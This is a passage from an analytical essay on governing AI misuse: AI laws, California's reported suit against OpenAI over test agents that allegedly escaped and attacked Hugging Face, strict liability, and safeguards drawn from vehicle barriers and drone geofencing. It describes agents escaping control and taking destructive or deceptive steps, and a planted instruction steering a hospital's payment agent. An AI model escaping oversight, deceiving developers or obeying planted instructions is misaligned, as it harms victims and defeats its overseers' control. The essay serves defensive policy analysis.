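| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, follow a published safety plan, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
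| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas | Don't intentionally design AI to encourage crime, violence or self-harm | $200,000 per violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | For its safety duties, developers of very large models | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code's examples of safeguards include monitoring requests and answers, limiting access to vetted users, and giving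 agents identifiers. The code gives providers two days to make a first report if their model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if it is involved in a person's death.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, then follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A similar New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

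These laws concentrate on very large harms. The extortion of 17 organisations with Claude Code would probably not have been a critical incident under SB 53, which mainly concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that escape or deceive their developers. A small company that builds a hacking agent on someone else's model may also fall outside the duties on developers. Texas's law covers small companies, but it requires intent and doesn't hold a developer liable just because someone else misused its system. Under all three American states' laws, only the state can seek the penalties, so a victim such as a hospital can't use these laws to recover its losses.

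### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The case concerns the agents' own conduct rather than misuse, but it is useful for testing what a developer should have foreseen.

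In his complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments and tested its models in a flawed environment, even though it knew they could find new weaknesses and carry out attacks, and sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

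If Bonta can prove the allegation about earlier escapes, it would be his best evidence. OpenAI would only have had to predict that escaped agents might attack someone, not which company they would attack. The complaint also relies on more than 80 losses of control during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of them, according to Xinhua. The total is weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen in July, because it includes incidents identified later. It is more relevant to Bonta's claim that the company misled the public.

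OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because a risk that the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee.

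Bonta relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits. The state's courts have accepted a broad nuisance claim against companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so Bonta needn't show that it helped anyone else. Since January 2026, California law has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

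In a misuse case, a criminal's decision comes between the company's conduct and the harm. Courts have often held that a deliberate crime by someone else relieves the defendant of responsibility, unless the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. Because AI companies have published reports on misuse, the whole industry can now foresee break-ins carried out with agents. But Cox could foresee piracy and gunmakers could foresee trafficking. If foreseeability were enough for liability, nearly every supplier of a useful tool would be responsible for crimes committed with it. A victim should also have to show that the supplier failed to take a reasonable precaution.

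### Strict liability

Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. In its fullest form, it makes a company pay for the harm its activity causes however careful the company was, as when a demolition firm's explosives damage a neighbour's house. Product liability is a narrower form, under which the injured person must still prove a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. A knife isn't defective just because it cuts, and an agent probably isn't defective just because it can scan a network. But an agent might be defective if it lacks a cheap safeguard that every competing product has.

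Plaintiffs are already bringing strict liability claims against OpenAI. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT combines strict liability with negligence, public nuisance and other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Courts will first have to decide whether an AI service is a product.

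One argument for strict liability is that victims can seldom prove what an AI company should have done, because the company holds the logs and keeps its safeguards partly secret. Another is that negligence law encourages a company to do what others in the industry do, while a company that pays for every break-in has reason to look for better safeguards. A third is that the company can spread the cost across its customers, whereas a hospital may never find the intruder to recover its losses from.

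In the earlier invented example, customers run a million honest network inventories a year, each worth $50, and intruders do $10 million of damage. If the provider had to pay for all the damage, the cost would be $10 per honest inventory, and the service could survive. A monitor that stopped 60% of the damage would save the provider $6 million a year, so the provider would have good reason to build one. But if a single intruder did another $1 billion of damage, the cost would rise to about $1,010 per honest inventory, and the provider would probably withdraw the service or refuse all but its best-known customers.

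That withdrawal might be worthwhile if the agent had made the billion-dollar attack possible, but it would achieve little if the intruder could have used a free scanner instead. Full strict liability would make the provider pay for all the damage, including harm that would have happened anyway. Courts could limit damages to the harm the agent added, but they would then have to estimate marginal risk, which developers measure inconsistently. Strict liability also does little about developers who can't pay, such as a small team that publishes open weights, unless the law requires insurance.

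Strict liability suits an agent's own unauthorised attacks better than its users' crimes. When a developer's test agents escape, the developer chose the test, controlled the environment and can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else, and it has no dishonest customer to blame. For users' crimes, a duty to take reasonable precautions and act on specific warnings would protect victims without making providers liable even when they had been careful.

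The European Union is moving partway towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to personal property and lost personal data without proving negligence, though they must still show a defect. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes just because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. The hospital couldn't recover its business losses under the directive, but a patient injured by a defective agent might have a claim.

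## Protecting targets and limiting where agents may act

A successful lawsuit may compensate the victim of a break-in, but the victim would be better off if the break-in had failed. Some protective measures work even when nobody can tell a harmful user from an honest one. Steel bollards, for example, can stop a lorry whether the driver is a terrorist, a drunk or someone having a heart attack, and pedestrians can still walk between them.

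*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the general approach adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues expect restrictions on models to become less effective as training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. More developers will therefore be able to build capable models, and some won't add safeguards.

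Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. A company facing spear phishing can keep its staff's contact details private to make the attack harder to attempt (avoidance). It can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files, so that a stolen password isn't enough to open them (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones to make a theft less damaging (remedy).

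### Where vehicle attacks kill most people

The count by Jenkins and Butterworth for the richer countries, from 2013 to mid-2025, shows where physical protection would help most.

| Target | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets open to vehicles | 59 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Outside public buildings | 42 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Public gatherings | 32 | 129 | 4.0 |
| Pedestrianised streets | 14 | 64 | 4.6 |
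| Bus, tram and rail stops | 6 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Airports | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The row for public gatherings must include the 86 deaths in Nice, because no other row is large enough. Without Nice, gatherings average 1.4 deaths per attack, and pedestrianised streets are clearly the deadliest places. Gatherings and pedestrianised streets together still account for 65% of the remaining deaths.

This concentration makes protection affordable, since a city can close off a Christmas market but not every pavement. In *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?*, Jenkins and Butterworth (2025) accept that nobody can redesign cities to separate people from vehicles, but they recommend barriers for transit stops, pedestrian areas, street markets and other gatherings.

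### Barriers and their gaps

Manufacturers test a barrier by crashing a vehicle into it. Under the American standard, a barrier rated M30 can stop a lorry of about 6.8 tonnes at 30 miles an hour. If the barrier is also rated P1, the lorry gets no more than a metre past it. A vehicle's energy is ½*mv*², so the same lorry at 50 mph has about 2.8 times as much energy as at 30.

New Orleans had movable bollards on Bourbon Street, but they often jammed, partly because Mardi Gras beads clogged their tracks. In November 2024 the city began replacing them, to have new ones ready for the Super Bowl in February. The work was unfinished on New Year's morning, when the attacker drove along the pavement past a police car blocking the road. The new bollards might not have stopped him either, because they were reportedly designed for impacts at only 10 mph, and at 30 mph the truck would have had nine times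 as much energy.

Barriers also have to open for emergency vehicles. In May 2025 police in Liverpool had blocked the streets around a football victory parade, but the man who drove into the crowd apparently got in by following an ambulance, according to Jenkins and Butterworth.

Crowds can also leave the protected area. On 25 July 2026 an attacker drove into people at Berlin's Pride celebrations, killing a woman and injuring about 29 others, though official counts differed. Two days later, Ottenheimer (2026) noted in *Fahrzeuganschlag beim Berliner Christopher Street Day, 25. Juli 2026* that the attacker used a park access road and hit people outside the protected area as the crowd was leaving. Ottenheimer argued that German security planning makes nobody responsible for the places where crowds actually stand.

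### Automatic brakes and geofences

If a vehicle gets past the barriers, its own equipment may still limit the harm. The stolen lorry that killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016 stopped after 70 to 80 metres. DW's *Automatic brakes stopped Berlin truck* (2016) cites a German media investigation that found the lorry's automatic brakes had stopped it after sensing a collision. The European Union had made such brakes compulsory on new lorries to reduce rear-end crashes. According to FOX61, the manufacturer confirmed that the lorry had the system, but this doesn't prove that the brakes stopped it, and earlier reports had credited the lorry's original driver, who was dying.

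DW's *Trucks as weapons* (2016) describes a braking system that warns the driver when the lorry gets too close to something ahead, and then brakes. The driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, because the sensors may register a car parked beside a narrow road as an obstruction. Once the sensors detect a collision, however, the system overrides the driver. Removing the driver's control at that point is sensible, because hardly any honest driver needs to keep accelerating after hitting something.

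One petition asked Germany's parliament to require manufacturers to fit immobilisers that would limit the damage when a vehicle hits people. Parliament closed the petition in November 2025 without granting the request (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

After the Berlin attack, security experts told Fortune (2016) that hauliers' real-time tracking could not prevent an attack with a hijacked lorry. According to DW, interfering with a moving lorry by remote control would be too dangerous. Geofencing is a gentler alternative. Software compares a vehicle's satellite position with a map and limits its speed inside marked zones.

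Sweden began exploring geofencing after a man drove a stolen lorry down a pedestrian street in Stockholm in April 2017, killing five people. The government asked its transport agency to test the technology with vehicle makers and cities. Swedish trials have included buses in Gothenburg that automatically slow down and switch to electric power in set zones. These trials show that geofencing can control a vehicle when its owner cooperates, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker, who could steal an older lorry without the software or jam the satellite signal of one that has it.

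### DJI ends its no-fly zones

Geofencing has been tested on a much larger scale with drones. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, introduced it in 2013 and extended it after someone crashed a DJI drone on the White House lawn in 2015. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, a drone could not take off inside a no-fly zone, and one approaching from outside would slow down and hover at the edge.

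On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the operator but doesn't stop the flight (DJI, 2025). It had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier. In November, it announced that it would make the change in all its remaining markets (DJI, 2025).

DJI had reasonable arguments for the change. It points out that regulators hold the operator responsible and have not required geofencing. They have instead chosen measures such as Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate. The old zones also delayed people who had permission to fly. An operator could get instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a flight near an airport, but then had to wait for DJI's staff to unlock the drone. DJI was particularly concerned about delays to public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. Its zones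 also didn't always match the FAA's maps.

Critics replied that a warning is a poor substitute for a block. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, cited substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer, and feared an "enormous impact" from its removal, particularly among pilots who know little about airspace rules. An earlier study reported by AVweb found that zones did little to deter operators if they only gave warnings or were easy to override. Remote ID doesn't fully replace a block either, because operators can switch it off on drones lighter than 250 grams, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

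ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study sponsored by the FAA, predicts that the change will bring more flights into protected areas. But its data, from November 2023 to November 2024, include many questionable flights made while DJI still enforced its zones. The researchers found no matching approval in the FAA's automated system for 47% of 335 flights near the airport in Daytona Beach, Florida, and 68% of 376 flights near Terre Haute, Indiana. Some of these operators may have had another kind of permission, but one drone took off from a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and a county jail.

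Later figures don't settle the question. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports 617 sightings near American airports from April to June 2025 and 601 in the same months of 2026. So sightings didn't keep rising after the change, but the article gives no figures for the year before it. Pilots can also be mistaken. After an airliner's crew reported a possible drone near Newark in June 2026, the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorised drone.

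DJI could probably have kept the block and removed most of the delay by letting an FAA approval unlock the drone automatically. This would have protected airports from careless pilots without holding up authorised ones. It would have been less effective against a determined attacker, who could alter the software or buy another company's drone. Experts in an Associated Press report carried by The Independent said the FAA should consider requiring all manufacturers to install geofencing. That would make switching brands less useful, but it wouldn't stop people from altering the software.

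### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent's permissions can be limited to one task, much as a drone can be unlocked for one approved flight. When a user assigns a task, software outside the language model issues a temporary credential that covers only the files, websites and payments the task requires. If the agent tries anything else, the service it contacts rejects the request. This is much safer than telling the model to follow the same rules, because an instruction planted in an email may cause the model to break a rule, but a bank's computer will still reject a payment that the credential doesn't cover.

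Limits on the rate or size of actions contain the harm after something has gone wrong. For example, a provider could let each new account scan only 50 addresses an hour until the network's owner confirms the work. An administrator with 40 machines could still scan them all within an hour, but an intruder would need 100 hours to scan 5,000 systems from one account.

An organisation can also require a second person to confirm certain actions. This works best for rare actions, such as paying a new supplier or deleting a database. An employee who has to approve 200 routine actions a day will soon stop reading them.

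All these limits depend on whoever runs the agent. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer will give it every permission it can use and confirm whatever it proposes. Only checks by the website or bank that receives the agent's requests still apply to him, and these work regardless of who built the agent. A bank can demand the same proof for a large transfer whether a person or an agent requests it, so it doesn't need to recognise agents or rely on agent identifiers.

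### One fraudulent payment

Suppose a hospital owes a cleaning company £48,000. A fraudster breaks into the company's mailbox, copies a genuine invoice and sends it to the hospital with new bank details. The hospital's agent reads incoming invoices and prepares the payments. The measures could stop the fraud at several points.

1. **Repair.** The fraudster got into the mailbox through a flaw in the company's email software. If the software's maker had received early access to a model that finds such flaws, it might have repaired this one first.
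2. **Permission for the task.** An accounts clerk asks the agent to pay the month's invoices. The agent's credential covers only suppliers' accounts already on file, so the payment system rejects the new one. The agent can only request a change.
3. **A second person.** A colleague telephones the cleaning company, using the number in the original contract, and learns that its bank details haven't changed. If the colleague uses the number on the invoice, the fraudster answers.
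4. **A limit on size.** If the colleague approves the change anyway, the hospital's system allows no more than £10,000 a day to a new account. Stealing the full £48,000 now takes five days, during which the real company may ask why it hasn't been paid.
5. **The bank.** The hospital's bank compares the name on the payment with the name on the receiving account. Large British banks began doing this in 2020. A mismatch produces a warning, and banks can also delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reason to suspect fraud.

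Steps 2 to 5 work the same way whether the agent misread an account number or obeyed a planted instruction, so the hospital doesn't have to work out which happened. A dishonest clerk is harder to stop, because the clerk could defeat step 2 by adding a fake supplier to the approved list, unless a colleague also has to confirm changes to the list.

These safeguards can delay payments to honest suppliers. If the cleaning company really had changed banks, it would have to wait for a telephone call and then receive its money over five days. The hospital could avoid most of this delay by lifting the daily limit after a successful call, but then a mistake during the call would expose the full amount.

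### Moving to softer targets

Attackers who meet a barrier may go somewhere else, but in vehicle attacks the barrier can still save lives. Attacks on ordinary streets killed 0.8 people on average, compared with 4.6 on pedestrianised streets. Diverting an attack from a pedestrianised street to an ordinary one might therefore prevent up to about four-fifths of the deaths, though, as with rented vehicles, the attackers' planning may explain part of the difference.

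Attackers lose much less by switching targets when they use software. An agent that fails to break into one hospital can try hundreds of others with almost no extra effort, and their patient records may be just as valuable. Protecting one hospital may therefore only change which hospital is breached.

Protection that covers everyone at once avoids much of this problem. When a company fixes a widely used email program and the update installs automatically, all its customers become harder to attack. Name checks also work best when every bank performs them, because otherwise a thief can open an account at a bank that doesn't. Even then, the thief may ask for payment abroad or in cryptocurrency.

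### Who pays for protection

It can seem unfair to make possible victims pay for defences against a tool that someone else sells. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warns that hundreds of operators of sensitive sites may need to buy counter-drone systems. DJI could have kept blocking flights with one piece of software, so protection probably costs more overall when each site has to buy its own.

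A provider can build a limit on scanning by its agents once, while every small firm would otherwise need to detect the scans itself. But the limit doesn't cover other companies' agents, so firms still need their own defences. It makes sense for providers to pay for the limits they can apply cheaply and for governments to help essential services that can't afford protection.

Governments can also shift fraud losses by law. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and receiver's companies split the cost, so a bank that opens accounts for fraudsters has a reason to check its customers more carefully. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities, but a hospital trust would bear its own loss.

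### Repairing flaws in time

The value of early access depends on how quickly defenders can repair flaws, and AI has made part of that work very fast. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair.

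Repairs take longer outside a contest because software maintainers have to check and release each one. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Some of the reports were recent, so this figure measures a backlog, not the usual speed of repair. But it suggests a capable model can find flaws much faster than maintainers can deal with them.

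A security patch protects customers only after they install it. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Capable agents make this comparison easier, so customers have less time to install the patch before an attack.

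Early access therefore helps most with software that updates itself, such as web browsers and cloud services. It does little for a hospital scanner that runs an old version of Windows and no longer gets updates from its manufacturer. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from the internet and block connections from all computers except the few that need its images. It can also keep copies of patient records offline, so it can still treat people if an intruder locks the originals.
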